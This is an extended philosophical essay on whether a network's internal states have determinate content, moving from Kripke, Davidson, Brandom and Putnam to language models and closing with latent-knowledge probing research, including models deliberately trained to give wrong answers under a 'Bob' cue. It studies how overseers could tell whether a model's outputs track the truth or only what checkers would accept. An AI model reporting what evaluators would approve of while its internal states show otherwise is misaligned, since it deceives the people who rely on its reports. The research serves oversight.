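Other speakers may say that Jones means addition by "plus" when her answers agree with theirs in enough cases, especially easy ones, and her mistakes are not bizarre. Saying this helps them judge whom they can deal with. Kripke's example is a grocer who reads "five red apples" on a slip, counts aloud to five and hands over an apple at each number. Customers who count in the same way can shop there without trouble. Kripke's Wittgenstein does not explain why people agree, and treats their agreement as a brute fact.

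The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes a Robinson Crusoe, alone since birth, who calls things "green" and feels sure he is right, but has nobody whose answers he could compare with his own. His confidence is the only test available, so if he feels confident that a blue thing is "green", then by that test it is. Kripke's Wittgenstein concludes that the idea of a rule guiding someone has no substance for one person considered in isolation.

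### Two people and an object

In *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, Davidson (2001) thinks that nobody could have beliefs without being open to surprise. Someone might believe there is a coin in their pocket, then empty the pocket and find none. If they are surprised and not merely startled, they notice a difference between what they believed and how things are. A believer must therefore have the concept of a belief, and with it the idea of a world that does not depend on what anyone believes.

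Talking to other people is enough to give someone this idea, since two people can disagree only if they are thinking about the same world. Davidson also wants to say that nothing else could provide it, but he admits that he does not know how to show this and offers an analogy instead. A person bolted to the ground could tell an object's direction but not its distance, because finding the distance requires looking from a second place. In Davidson's view, another person provides that second place for thought. In what he calls triangulation, two people react to the same object and to each other's reactions, and language connects them.

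Triangulation might also help explain why a thought is about a zebra rather than about patterns of light on the retina. Two people looking at a zebra from different places have different patterns on their retinas, but both react to the same zebra.

Verheggen (2018), in *Davidson's Semantic Externalism*, finds two steps in Davidson's case for the view that meaning depends on things outside the speaker, one based on radical interpretation and the other on triangulation. In her own version of the triangulation argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, only someone aware that they might be mistaken can have standards of correctness, and only conversation with another person about a shared world can produce this awareness. The two speakers don't have to use words in the same way, so someone who speaks only Welsh and someone who speaks only Basque meet Verheggen's requirement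 if they understand each other. They would not meet the communitarian requirement that a speaker mean what the other members of some community mean.

### Keeping track of commitments

Robert Brandom explains meaning by what speakers may and must say to one another. Someone who says "the diamond is in the vault" becomes committed to further claims, such as that the diamond is in the building, and can no longer consistently say that it is in Antwerp. They are entitled to the claim if they have just seen the diamond there, but not if they only dreamed about it. Other people keep score of these commitments and entitlements, and challenge a speaker who doesn't honour them. For Brandom, the commitments and entitlements fully capture what the speaker means.

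On this account, world content and verdict content are clearly different. People usually accept "The diamond is in the vault" and "The checkers would say that the diamond is in the vault" together, but only the first commits a speaker to denying that a thief has it.

| Account | What correctness requires | Could someone alone from birth meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wittgenstein's diary argument | A standard that doesn't depend on the thinker's own impression of being right, and that others could in principle understand | Yes |
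| Kripke's solution | Other people with whose answers we can compare the thinker's | Not if we consider the person in isolation |
| Davidson and Verheggen | Conversation with at least one other person about a shared world, and awareness that one might be mistaken | No |
| Brandom | People who hold one another to commitments and judge what entitles them to a claim | No |

### Whether thinkers need company

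Simon Blackburn objected to Kripke's solution on the grounds that a community's dispositions are as finite as one person's. All the answers people will ever give fit addition, but they also fit a function that differs from addition only for numbers nobody will reach. Kripke can reply that he never claimed agreement fixes what Jones means, only that it entitles people to say she means addition. But he would then be giving up on determinate content, because if agreement does not fix what Jones means, it can't fix what a network's states represent either.

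The reply may not even be consistent. "Say that Jones means addition only if her answers agree with ours" is itself a rule, and the sceptic can ask what makes it that rule rather than one that changes next year. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the sentence "Let's write a fugue!" Perhaps a speaker uses it correctly if he plans to write a fugue, or perhaps if he plans to write a fugue before a certain date or a novel after it. Someone who denies that there are facts about meaning has no way to choose between these two conditions. Wright (1984) had already doubted that Kripke's solution was coherent.

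Davidson thought Kripke's problem had a relatively simple solution. The longer we succeed in interpreting someone as adding, the better our grounds for expecting them to go on adding. This is true of our evidence, but the sceptic asked what makes an answer to a sum correct. Davidson adds that speakers intend their listeners to understand them in a particular way, and can fail to carry out this intention. But an intention also has content, so the sceptic can ask the same question about it.

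Ludwig, in *Triangulating on Thought and Norms*, asks whether a second individual would help if a solitary one could not have thoughts. Two people who have discussed only green things before the date used to define "grue" will agree about "green", but their agreement fits "grue" as well. Verheggen can accept that a second set of reactions is not enough, because she claims only that a creature with standards of correctness must have talked to someone. She believes that nobody can explain those standards in terms of anything simpler. Brandom is more ambitious, because he wants to explain meaning by norms without assuming that anybody means anything. An objection in the encyclopedia is that a pattern of noises people *ought* to make may fit several interpretations, just as a pattern of noises they do make does.

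A Crusoe who has been alone all his life is hard to imagine but doesn't seem impossible. Suppose he cuts a cross in every tree whose fruit makes him ill. One day he marks a harmless tree by mistake and leaves the poisonous one next to it unmarked. He eats from the unmarked tree, falls ill, and moves the cross. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker argue that a practice needs many occasions but not many people, and Blackburn points out that Crusoe can interact with signs he made in the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a Crusoe is compatible with Wittgenstein's diary argument, because he lives in a world that does not depend on his impressions of it. Language might still be essentially social, just as chess is essentially a game for two although people sometimes play against themselves.

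Humphrey (1996) defends Kripke in *Kripke's Wittgenstein and the Impossibility of Private Language* by distinguishing a physically isolated person from a person *considered* in isolation, and argues that Kripke's Wittgenstein denies only that the latter can follow a rule. If we watched Crusoe, we could compare his crosses with our own judgments about the fruit and say that he was following a rule. But whether he marked the wrong tree hardly seems to depend on whether anyone compares him with other people. Azzouni (2010) notes in *The Rule-Following Paradox and the Impossibility of Private Rule-Following* that philosophers have also taken Kripke's reading to undermine the idea that a Crusoe could do mathematics entirely alone.

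Someone who agrees with Verheggen could make a better reply. Crusoe can tell from his illness that something has gone wrong, but the cross on the harmless tree is a mistake only if crosses mean "makes me ill". If they mean "makes me ill or has a forked trunk", and the harmless tree has a forked trunk, he marked it correctly. Perhaps only someone who has had to answer another person's objections can have one of these standards rather than the other. This is a difficulty for Crusoe, but it isn't obvious how a companion would remove it, since the companion's objections will also fit more than one standard.

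Animals are a problem for Davidson in particular. A rat that plans a route through a blocked passage seems to have an inaccurate map, even though it has no language. Davidson allows that a creature without language can tell colours and shapes apart, learn, and react to new things as it did to old ones. He denies that this amounts to belief, and concludes that "rationality is a social trait".

Even if he is right about belief, his argument doesn't extend to every representation. It depends on the claim that a believer must be able to recognise that a belief was false, but the rat's map can be wrong about the maze without the rat ever recognising this. Language may still be necessary for finer distinctions. Nothing in a toad's life seems to settle whether its visual state represents a fly or food, whereas two people who disagreed about a poisoned fly could soon make clear which they meant.

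### Standards that everyone can fail to meet

Kripke's assertion conditions suggest that if people's habits of correction give words their content, that content can't go beyond what those people are able to correct. Suppose the meaning of "the diamond was in the vault at midnight" consists in the circumstances in which people may assert it. Once a fire has destroyed the vault and all the records, no one is entitled to assert or deny the sentence, which raises Dummett's doubts again.

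A whole community would also have trouble being wrong. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states the communal condition that "green" applies to an object if and only if other people are inclined to apply it. Blackburn objects that whatever seems right to the community is then right, which was supposed to be the problem with Crusoe's situation. Wright reads Kripke as holding that the conclusion about private language has no counterpart for a whole community. But we would then need to explain why Crusoe needs an outside check if a community doesn't.

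Traders in an imaginary village call a coin "full weight" if it balances a standard coin. All their scales have worn in the same way, so everyone now accepts coins that are slightly too light, and nobody in the village can detect the error. When a visitor arrives with a better scale, the traders say that everyone had been wrong, not that the coins were full weight until then. Because their willingness to withdraw a unanimous verdict is part of how they use the words, being full weight is different from being accepted as full weight.

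The members of a practice can therefore all fail to meet the standard it sets, as long as they treat agreement as evidence rather than proof. Davidson held that truth "cannot be limited to what we can or could determine to be true". McDowell, George Wilson and others think that even Kripke's Wittgenstein can keep truth-conditions and need only give up a certain picture of how they explain meaning. If so, once we are entitled to say that Jones means *diamond* by "diamond", we can add that her sentence about midnight is true if and only if the diamond was there.

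The traders' habit of withdrawing verdicts allows their words to have truth-conditions beyond what any *given* verifier can detect. It is less clear that this habit allows their words to express truths that nobody could ever recognise. The traders change their minds only when somebody has found something out, so their behaviour fits both the standard "what the coin really weighs" and the standard "what the best possible scale would show". This is the theoretical slack that Wright found in the tribe's board game. The realist can still appeal to compositionality, but that argument does not rest on how people correct each other. Wilson suggests that what we mean "gets settled only over the course of time", which would leave some such cases open until people had to decide them.

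The checkers at the vault resemble the traders. When they watch the replayed footage, they all say that the diamond is safe, but if a guard then opens the door and shows them an empty pedestal, they take it back. Their use of "the diamond is in the vault" therefore gives the sentence world content, even on a night when they are all wrong. Grounding content in a shared practice favours verdict content only if being right is the same as everyone agreeing, and the checkers don't treat it that way.

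### A code inside one network

Suppose that some layers of the vault's predictor produce a code, a pattern of activations that only later layers use. This code isn't private in Wittgenstein's sense, because researchers can record every value of it and anyone can inspect the diamonds and cameras it seems to track. But the diarist's problem remains, because something has to make one use of the code a mistake and not just a change in how the code is used.

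Training provides one kind of correction, because the camera's recording, like the manometer's reading, does not depend on what the predictor expected. But it shares the manometer's drawback, since a code corrected only by footage might mean only "footage of a diamond", unless later footage revealed some of the thefts. The training algorithm also responds only to errors in the forecast and has no correct intermediate steps to compare against, so a wrong forecast doesn't show which step was the mistake.

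Other parts of the network could produce results that conflict with the code, but if they rely on the same video, their agreement with it adds little evidence that it is correct. A part that received readings from a scale under the pedestal would be a better check. When the scale and the camera conflicted, the network could give less weight to one of them, which would be something like noticing a mistake. But this would not satisfy Brandom, because the parts of a predictor don't hold one another to commitments.

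Two separate networks come closer to Davidson's triangle. Zhang (2026), in *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon*, trained pairs of networks to meet at a treasure on a five-by-five grid. Each network received its own position and the treasure's but not its partner's, and sent its partner one of four symbols at every step. Pairs that developed their own code took 28.7 steps on average, while pairs using a code Zhang designed took 43.2. Zhang argues that such a pair forms its own community, in which success at the task provides the public standard of correctness that Wittgenstein demanded.

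The experiment is weak evidence for this. Each network could walk to the treasure in at most eight steps and wait there, so the task didn't require messages. The symbols did carry some information, since a probe could identify the sender's situation from them 58% of the time, against 25% by chance. But a failure to meet doesn't show that a symbol was false, because the receiver might have misread it. And if the only reward is for meeting, a symbol could equally well mean "I am north of the treasure" or "I am about to go south".

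*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes a similar claim about another code that artificial agents developed. It argues that the code qualifies as what Wittgenstein called a language game because it has regular use, public criteria of correctness and a place in coordinated activity. Regular use and coordination are easy to observe, but even a thermostat and a boiler have both. The criteria of correctness are harder to establish. In *Machines of Meaning*, Nunes and Antunes (2024) also allow that a machine might learn its symbols in a community that includes other machines.

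Interpretability researchers could do the correcting themselves by comparing the predictor's code with what is in the vault and labeling every run in which the two disagree as an error. If they only watch, they are like people observing Crusoe, and by Kripke's test they may say that the state means *diamond* as long as it agrees with them often enough. But Davidson requires each party to react to the other, and the network doesn't react to its observers. If the researchers use their labels to retrain it, it does react, but their corrections are then just more training. This could give the state a standard from then on, but it would not show that the state already had one, just as a new rule at the warehouse would not show what the old ticks meant.

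An internal code can therefore meet the requirement behind the diary argument, but not Davidson's or Brandom's. That is a serious objection only if all content, not just belief or speech, requires interaction with others. The rat's map is a good reason to doubt that all content does.

### Whether language models take part

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that language models do not participate in the shared practice, even though chatbots use human words and people answer them. People decide whether an output is correct and answer for its consequences, and an output has no standing until people accept it. Following Brandom, Fenoglio holds that making a claim means occupying a position in which others can challenge and penalise you. No test of ability could show that a model occupies such a position, so more capable models are no closer to occupying one.

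Fenoglio does not think self-monitoring changes this. In one experiment, Lindsey inserted patterns for known concepts into models' activations and found that the models could sometimes report them, though very unreliably. Fenoglio thinks this shows a causal connection between a model's states and its reports, but doesn't make the reports commitments.

Fenoglio attributes the asymmetry to what language games require, not to current technology, but leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system the required position. If they could, the asymmetry depends at least partly on how people have chosen to treat these systems.

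Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that language models already participate in a shared practice. When a model writes that the capital of France is Paris, readers can infer that Paris is in France, and the model adjusts its answers when someone corrects it. Leighton calls this sensitivity to norms. On this view, models still lack responsibility, because they don't treat their claims as commitments that others can hold them to. Leighton and Fenoglio therefore largely agree about what models do, but disagree about whether it counts as participation. Brandom's theory supports Fenoglio's position, since it makes commitment essential to meaning. Leighton does not rely on a complete theory of meaning, and compares a model's outputs to maps and written notes, which have content without having minds.

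Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, apply Brandom's theory to language models more favourably. They find a source of norms in feedback training and propose a consensus theory of truth for models. If this theory counts an answer as true whenever the raters would agree on it, it removes the difference between getting the facts right and matching the raters' verdict. Raters can discover that they were all wrong, just as the vault's checkers can, so their practice gives no reason to define truth in this way.

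These disputes are mainly about what models write. A model that writes "the diamond is in the vault" uses words whose standards people had established before anyone trained it, but nobody has ever used the underlying activations to communicate.

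## Whether models inherit content from human language

The words a language model writes had meanings before the model was trained. If the model's internal states also inherit those meanings, the states could have definite truth-conditions that did not originate in the model. This would take two steps. The model's words would have to inherit their meanings from the human language community, and the internal states that produce those words would have to inherit meanings from them. The first step has much better support than the second.

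### Referring to what one cannot identify

Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and neither can many other English speakers. Yet if one of them points to an elm and says "This is a beech", the sentence is false. The speaker's beliefs don't explain why, since the speaker may believe exactly the same things about both kinds of tree. Putnam explained this by a division of linguistic labour, in which most speakers rely on the few who can tell the trees apart. His explanation is a form of semantic externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head.

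Saul Kripke gave a similar account of names. Somebody names a baby, other people pick up the name, and they pass it on to people who never meet its bearer. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, illustrate this with Luke, a logic student who has read one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. The sentence wrongly credits Peano with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he is talking about Peano and says something false, even though his only belief about "Peano" is true of Gödel.

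Tyler Burge extended externalism from words to thoughts. He imagined a man with arthritis who comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. A doctor tells him that arthritis affects only the joints, and he accepts the correction. Burge argued that the man had held a false belief about arthritis, not a true belief about a broader ailment for which he had a private concept. If he had grown up among people who used "arthritis" for the broader ailment, he could have had the same body and experiences but a different belief, which might have been true.

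All these speakers use sentences that they could not check for themselves, though a botanist, a historian or a doctor could. In Putnam's best-known example, the experts could not check either. The liquid in the lakes of an imaginary planet, Twin Earth, looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. No chemist in 1750 could have told the two liquids apart, but Putnam held that "water" on Earth already referred to H₂O, so a traveller from Earth who called the other liquid "water" would have been wrong.

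The Twin Earth example also shows that deferring to experts doesn't turn world content into verdict content. The best chemists of 1750 would have called XYZ "water", and on Putnam's view they would have been mistaken. Speakers rely on experts to find out what a word applies to, but the experts' opinion doesn't determine what it applies to. So if a model inherits the community's meaning for "diamond", that meaning covers all diamonds, including those experts would misidentify.

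### Whether a model's words refer

The vector grounding problem also arises for words, because a language model learns only from written symbols, and a sceptic can object that no arrangement of symbols determines what those symbols refer to. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller compare such a model to an intelligent octopus that eavesdrops on people's messages and learns to imitate their use of the word "coconut" without ever encountering a coconut.

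Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the marks have a history that connects them to Peano. People wrote "Peano" in the training text because of a chain of uses that leads back to him, and Luke didn't need to know anything about that chain to use the name. Ants that happen to trace the same sentence in the sand have no such connection. Mandelkern and Linzen also imagine Izzy, who has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a screen for exchanging text. If he learned to write normally, most people would accept that his "Peano" referred to Peano.

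Izzy is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But he has a human mind, so the example doesn't show that a system without one can refer. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant sense.

Kripke thought that a chain of uses preserves a name's reference only if each person who picks up the name intends to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you have started a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need some such intention, but think it can't be very sophisticated, because small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities.

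In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that models lack even simple intentions of this kind. When a person says "A bat is stuck in the window", the speaker's intention determines whether the sentence is about an animal or sports equipment. They conclude that if nothing in a model plays this role, the model's sentence means neither, and readers supply whatever meaning it seems to have.

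Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in part that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the model's first step. As Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, a transformer repeatedly recalculates each word's vector from the words around it, so "bat" soon has different activations in a passage about caves than in one about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also hold that a person's intention may simply be a matter of which of two concepts led them to say "bat". Two different internal states that each lead a model to write "bat" would at least be candidates for the role those concepts play, though they would still need content of their own.

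Other philosophers try not to rely on the model's intentions. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, distinguishes what a speaker refers to from what their words refer to, and argues that a model's names can inherit reference from the training text even if the model has no mental states. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication and appeals instead to the intentions behind the system's design. But under this proposal, if two teams built the same model, one as a chatbot and the other to measure how probable sentences are, it might turn out that only the chatbot's sentences meant anything, which would be strange.

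Inheriting reference from a community also doesn't guarantee that the reference is determinate. In Britain, "There is something in the boot" may be about a car, while in Canada it is about footwear. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model trained on text from many communities may belong to all of them, and that this could make the reference of its words less determinate than a person's. The surrounding conversation will often help determine which community's word the model is using, but if the model writes the sentence without context, there may be no fact about which one it is.

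### Libraries and librarians

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether a language model is more like a library, which contains many sentences about Shakespeare but has no thoughts about him, or a librarian, who can think about him and say something new. They call a word's reference basic if it comes from someone with beliefs, desires and intentions, and derivative if it depends on an earlier use. For example, if a page of a biography blows into a faulty photocopier, the name "Shakespeare" on the copy still refers to the poet, even though nobody intended to make the copy and the photocopier represents nothing.

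Unlike photocopiers, language models write new sentences. Lederman and Mahowald think these sentences can also have derivative meaning, and they compare two simpler programs to show how. One picks single words at random from a collection of texts. Each word still refers, but if the program happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the string is not a meaningful sentence, because the words came together by chance. The other program takes an existing sentence and replaces the name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". This is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the sentence's structure. In their view, language models reliably preserve intelligibility, since they produce intelligible text when trained on it and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

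Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a community might speak English*, which has the same sentences as English but with all different meanings. A model trained on that community's texts would have the same weights as one trained on English and write the same sentences, so they conclude that models aren't sensitive to intelligibility. But English* texts are intelligible to English* speakers, so the example changes what the sentences mean without making them less intelligible. It does show that two identical networks could write words that refer to different things, much as people on Earth and Twin Earth do. If externalism is true, nobody can work out what a model's words refer to from its activations alone.

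New names are harder to explain by comparing models to libraries. Lederman and Mahowald asked ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had used it for him before, so no chain of earlier uses connects it to him. Lederman and Mahowald also propose asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which would not have existed before the model drew them.

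Lederman and Mahowald consider whether the new name might depend on the intentions of the people who gave feedback in training, built the model, wrote the prompt or read the answer. They find a problem with each suggestion. Against the prompt writer's intentions, for example, a program could assemble the same prompt by chance, and the answer would still seem to be about Robespierre. They think the reader's intentions are the most promising source, but a reader can understand a sentence that the wind has written in sand just as well, even though it means nothing.

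Their own suggestion relies on interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. The simplest explanation of the Starlight answer may be that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. They treat this as some evidence that models have beliefs and intentions, and as better evidence that models have representational states of some kind.

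If this explanation is right, the new name gets its reference from an internal state, which reverses the usual order of inheritance. But the model may not have represented any particular person when it first produced the name "Marion Starlight". The description "born in the 18th century" fits many people, and each further detail may have narrowed the field until only Robespierre fitted. Researchers could test this by looking for a state connected with Robespierre before the name appears, replacing it with one connected with Danton, and checking whether the biography changes to match Danton.

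### Meaningful words without meaningful states

Grindrod argues that philosophers have often applied the wrong kind of theory to language models. A theory of mental content explains how a thought or perception comes to be about something, while a theory of linguistic content explains how a word does. Speakers can use a language that already exists, so producing a meaningful word may require less than having a meaningful thought.

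One theory Grindrod applies is Gareth Evans's account of names, which divides a name's users into producers and consumers. Producers deal directly with the thing named and add to the community's information about it, while consumers rely on that information. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", for example. Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use, since they store the associated information but never deal directly with the things named. Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops this requirement.

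On the other theory, Ruth Millikan's, people keep reproducing a word because it is useful to both speakers and hearers, and a use of the word gets its meaning from this history, whatever the speaker is thinking at the time. Grindrod argues that a model's words belong to the same history, because the model learned when to produce them from the patterns that their usefulness had created.

Grindrod is much less confident about internal states. A model could learn to predict text in an invented language whose words refer to nothing, so success at prediction doesn't show that its states have the function of tracking the world. Grindrod also finds it odd that feedback training, a relatively small addition, would give them that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière, who base their main argument on feedback, would disagree. But even if they are right that the states have content, Grindrod's argument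 shows that the meaning of a model's words is not enough to establish this.

### From the word to the state

A state that makes a model write "diamond" need not represent diamonds, even if the word refers to diamonds. A pattern of electric charge inside a photocopier, for example, produces the word "Shakespeare" without representing anyone.

The inference can also fail when the state does have content. A press officer who announces that the minister has resigned may be thinking only about what the editor of the evening news wants to hear, but the announcement is still about the minister. Similarly, a reporter at the vault may write "the diamond is in the vault" because one of its states forecasts that the checkers would agree. The sentence inherits its content from English and is about the diamond, while the state may be about the checkers' verdict. So even when an output sentence is true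 or false, we cannot infer from it which truth-condition the state behind it has.

Several kinds of state might lead a model to write "diamond", and we can distinguish them by how they should respond to other texts. For example, "Herkimer diamonds" are quartz crystals from New York State. Suppose that the model has learned this but the checkers have not:

| What the state represents | Response to "Herkimer diamond" | Response to "diamant" in a French text about the gem |
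|---|---|---|
| The English word "diamond" | active | inactive |
| Diamonds | inactive | active |
| What the checkers would call a diamond | active | active |

The table shows how each state would respond if it made no mistakes. A real state might make some, so one surprising response wouldn't settle what it represents.

Burge's example suggests why a state might share the word's content and be wrong by the word's standard. The man's belief was about arthritis partly because he was ready to accept correction from people who knew more. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, reports a similar condition from Patrick Butlin. If a system learns that experts don't apply a concept to certain things, it must be disposed to stop applying it to them too. Butlin thought chatbots could meet his conditions because they learn from the people they talk to, but Søgaard argues that models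 trained only on text also seem to meet them.

This condition applies to internal states as well as words, so it is more useful here than the history of the training text. But it doesn't exclude verdict content on its own, because a forecast of the checkers' opinion should also change if an expert corrects the checkers. Researchers could instead correct only the model, telling it that a stone is quartz and that the checkers still believe it is a diamond. If the state then stops classifying the stone as a diamond, it tracks the word's standard rather than the checkers' opinion.

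Søgaard gives another reason to look inside the model. Suppose two models learn from the same texts to complete "Benny slams the ____" with "door", one because it has connected slamming with doors and the other only because it has connected Benny with doors. Both have the same causal link to people who know what doors are, but it would be odd to credit them with the same understanding. Søgaard therefore favours a mixed account, in which a model's internal structure matters more for words such as colour terms and chains of use matter more for names. Rhee similarly objects that a chain of uses connects a name to its bearer but does not explain how a model selects the right information about that bearer, as when it distinguishes Paris in France from Paris in Texas. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the view of the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick, who treats it as an empirical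 question whether a model's representations have the structure that grounding requires.

A model's internal state can plausibly inherit the content of "diamond" if it is active for the gem under many descriptions, helps the model reason about the gem, and responds to corrections as the word's users do. The state would also have to represent where the diamond is to share the truth-condition of the sentence "the diamond is in the vault".

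### States and models without words

Many of a model's states probably match no single word. A long phrase may describe such a state accurately without being the source of its content. A biologist can describe in English what a frog's eye detects, for example, but the frog does not inherit that content from English. A state could inherit its content piece by piece if it were built from states that share the meanings of ordinary words. Otherwise, its content would have to come from its causes, its function in the model or its relations to other states.

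The same is true of models that never learned from language. Some of these are still indirectly connected to words. In an example Søgaard takes from Cappelen and Dever, programmers label each training case "high risk" or "low risk" by hand, and the network's two outputs could inherit the meanings of those labels. The vault's predictor learned from unlabelled video, so it has no labels whose meanings it could inherit. If people later attach a reporter that produces English sentences, those sentences will have their usual English meanings, but the predictor's existing states will not gain any new content.

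### A distinction finer than the word

"Jade" is a name for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which can look very similar. Nobody distinguished them until 1863, when the French chemist Alexis Damour showed that they differ in composition. Suppose that in 1763 the vault holds a lump of jade that is in fact jadeite. The vault's predictor has learned from video and measurements of many stones, and has one state that is active for jadeite and another for nephrite. The vault then turns the jadeite into nephrite, without any visible change. The owners ask whether the jade is still there, and the reporter answers "yes".

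The jadeite state can't have inherited its content from the word "jade", which doesn't distinguish the minerals. It probably doesn't represent the checkers' verdict either, because they would call both minerals jade and the state responds to only one. Its content must come from the predictor's own history and workings. Jadeite is denser than nephrite, so if the state developed only from weighing stones, it might represent jadeite or merely *green stone that is heavy for its size*. If a dense green fake triggered the state, the state would be false if it represented jadeite but true if it represented heavy green stone. If the state also helped the predictor forecast how the stones scratch, break and react to heat, jadeite would explain that success better than weight alone.

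A language model could have reached the same distinction if merchants had often written about heavier and lighter jade from different places. Its internal state would then have been more fine-grained than the word "jade", but its word would still have meant what it meant in the community.

Whether there is jade in the vault depends on what the word applied to in 1763:

| What "jade" applied to | Lump before the change (jadeite) | Lump after the change (nephrite) |
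|---|---|---|
| Both minerals | jade | jade |
| Only the mineral that most known samples belonged to, supposing this was nephrite | not jade | jade |
| Nephrite, with nothing yet settled about jadeite | no fact | jade |

Putnam himself described "jade" as a word for both minerals, although his account of "water" might seem to favour the second row. If people had applied "jade" freely to samples of each mineral and cared mainly about colour and toughness, the first row is the most natural reading. On that reading, the vault contains jade both before and after the change, and no expert of 1763 would have disagreed.

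But the owners asked whether *the* jade is "still" there, so the answer also depends on whether the original lump has survived. Jadeite contains sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium and magnesium, so the change would have to replace much of the lump's material. "The jade is still there" is true if the same lump now has a new composition, but false if a different lump has taken its place, even though there is still jade in the vault. The way people used "jade" in 1763 doesn't seem to settle which description is correct, and there may be no fact about which is.

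Even if "yes" is true, it leaves out something the owners might care about a great deal. A better reporter would answer that there is still jade in the vault, but that it has changed in a way the owners have no word for. To give this answer, the reporter would have to recognise where its distinctions are finer than the owners'.

If people later learned the distinction, they could introduce the word "jadeite" and ask about it directly, as grandmasters have learned new chess concepts from a program's internal states. On the first row of the table, learning the distinction would not make the earlier statement that there was jade in the vault false. The new word would not give the predictor's state a content it had lacked, but it would let people test whether the state had tracked jadeite or only density.

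They might instead decide to keep "jade" for jadeite alone. A reporter that adopted this later meaning too early would mislead the owners of 1763, who would take the word in its old sense. Suppose, for example, that people call every clear drink "water", including the moonshine they keep in a bottle. A thief pours out the moonshine and fills the bottle with H₂O. If a reporter uses "water" as a modern chemist would, it can truthfully tell them that the bottle contains water, and they will conclude that nobody has touched their drink.

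What models write can also change meanings. *Technohybridism* (2026) points out that if meaning depends on a community's practices, a technology that takes part in those practices can alter them. If a model reported two kinds of jade and showed people how to tell them apart by weight, people might inherit the distinction from the model. In Evans's terms, the model would then be acting more like a producer than a consumer.

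## What experiments show about the content of internal states

If people in 1763 had known how to tell jadeite from nephrite, they could have tested whether the predictor's state tracked the mineral or only its density. Researchers can test other rival contents in the same way. To choose between world content and verdict content, they need cases that the verifier gets wrong and they get right. They can then check whether the state follows the facts or the verdict, and whether changing the state changes what the network does.

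The network also needs enough information to get these cases right. If the footage misleads the network as well as the checkers, a state with world content will be active by mistake. The vault is imaginary, so researchers have mostly used language models, replacing the mistaken checkers with a fictional character, an opponent in a game or a set of wrong labels.

### A search without labels

When people label the training data for a probe, their mistakes go into the labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues looked for a truth direction that needed no labels. They turned each question into two texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no", and recorded the model's activations for both. A probe gives the "yes" text a probability *p*⁺ of being true and the "no" text a probability *p*⁻. Training adjusts the probe to make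 this quantity small on average:

(*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻))² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. The other term stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time.

The verdicts of consistent checkers would also make this quantity small, which is the general weakness of coherence tests. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that the method first removes the difference in wording between the two texts, and that the most prominent remaining difference may not be knowledge. Probes can also do well by luck. Fabien Roger found that some probes with random weights did well once he had chosen which end of their scale meant "true".

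Levinstein and Herrmann found a different problem with probes trained on labelled statements. Probes trained on plain statements failed on the same statements with a "not" in them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found an extreme case in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." In layers 4 to 10, these probes got negated sentences almost perfectly backwards, as we would expect if they tracked whether the city and the country belong together. In the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences handled negation well. So the failure with "not" shows that some probes don't measure truth, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of truth.

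### Models that err on cue

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer some questions incorrectly. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve sets of questions, making 96 models. The training answers were correct when the prompt contained the name "Alice" but had a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition questions, for example, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 37 + 15 = 62.

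The researchers then trained probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every pair backwards. In the middle layers, the probes usually still gave the right answer when the model gave Bob's. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between following Bob and following the truth.

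A harder test used only Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for testing. The best method scored 0.79, closing about 75% of the gap between probes trained on Bob's own answers (0.53) and probes trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts (0.87). In later layers, some probes switched to predicting the model's upcoming output, so the result depends on which layer researchers probe.

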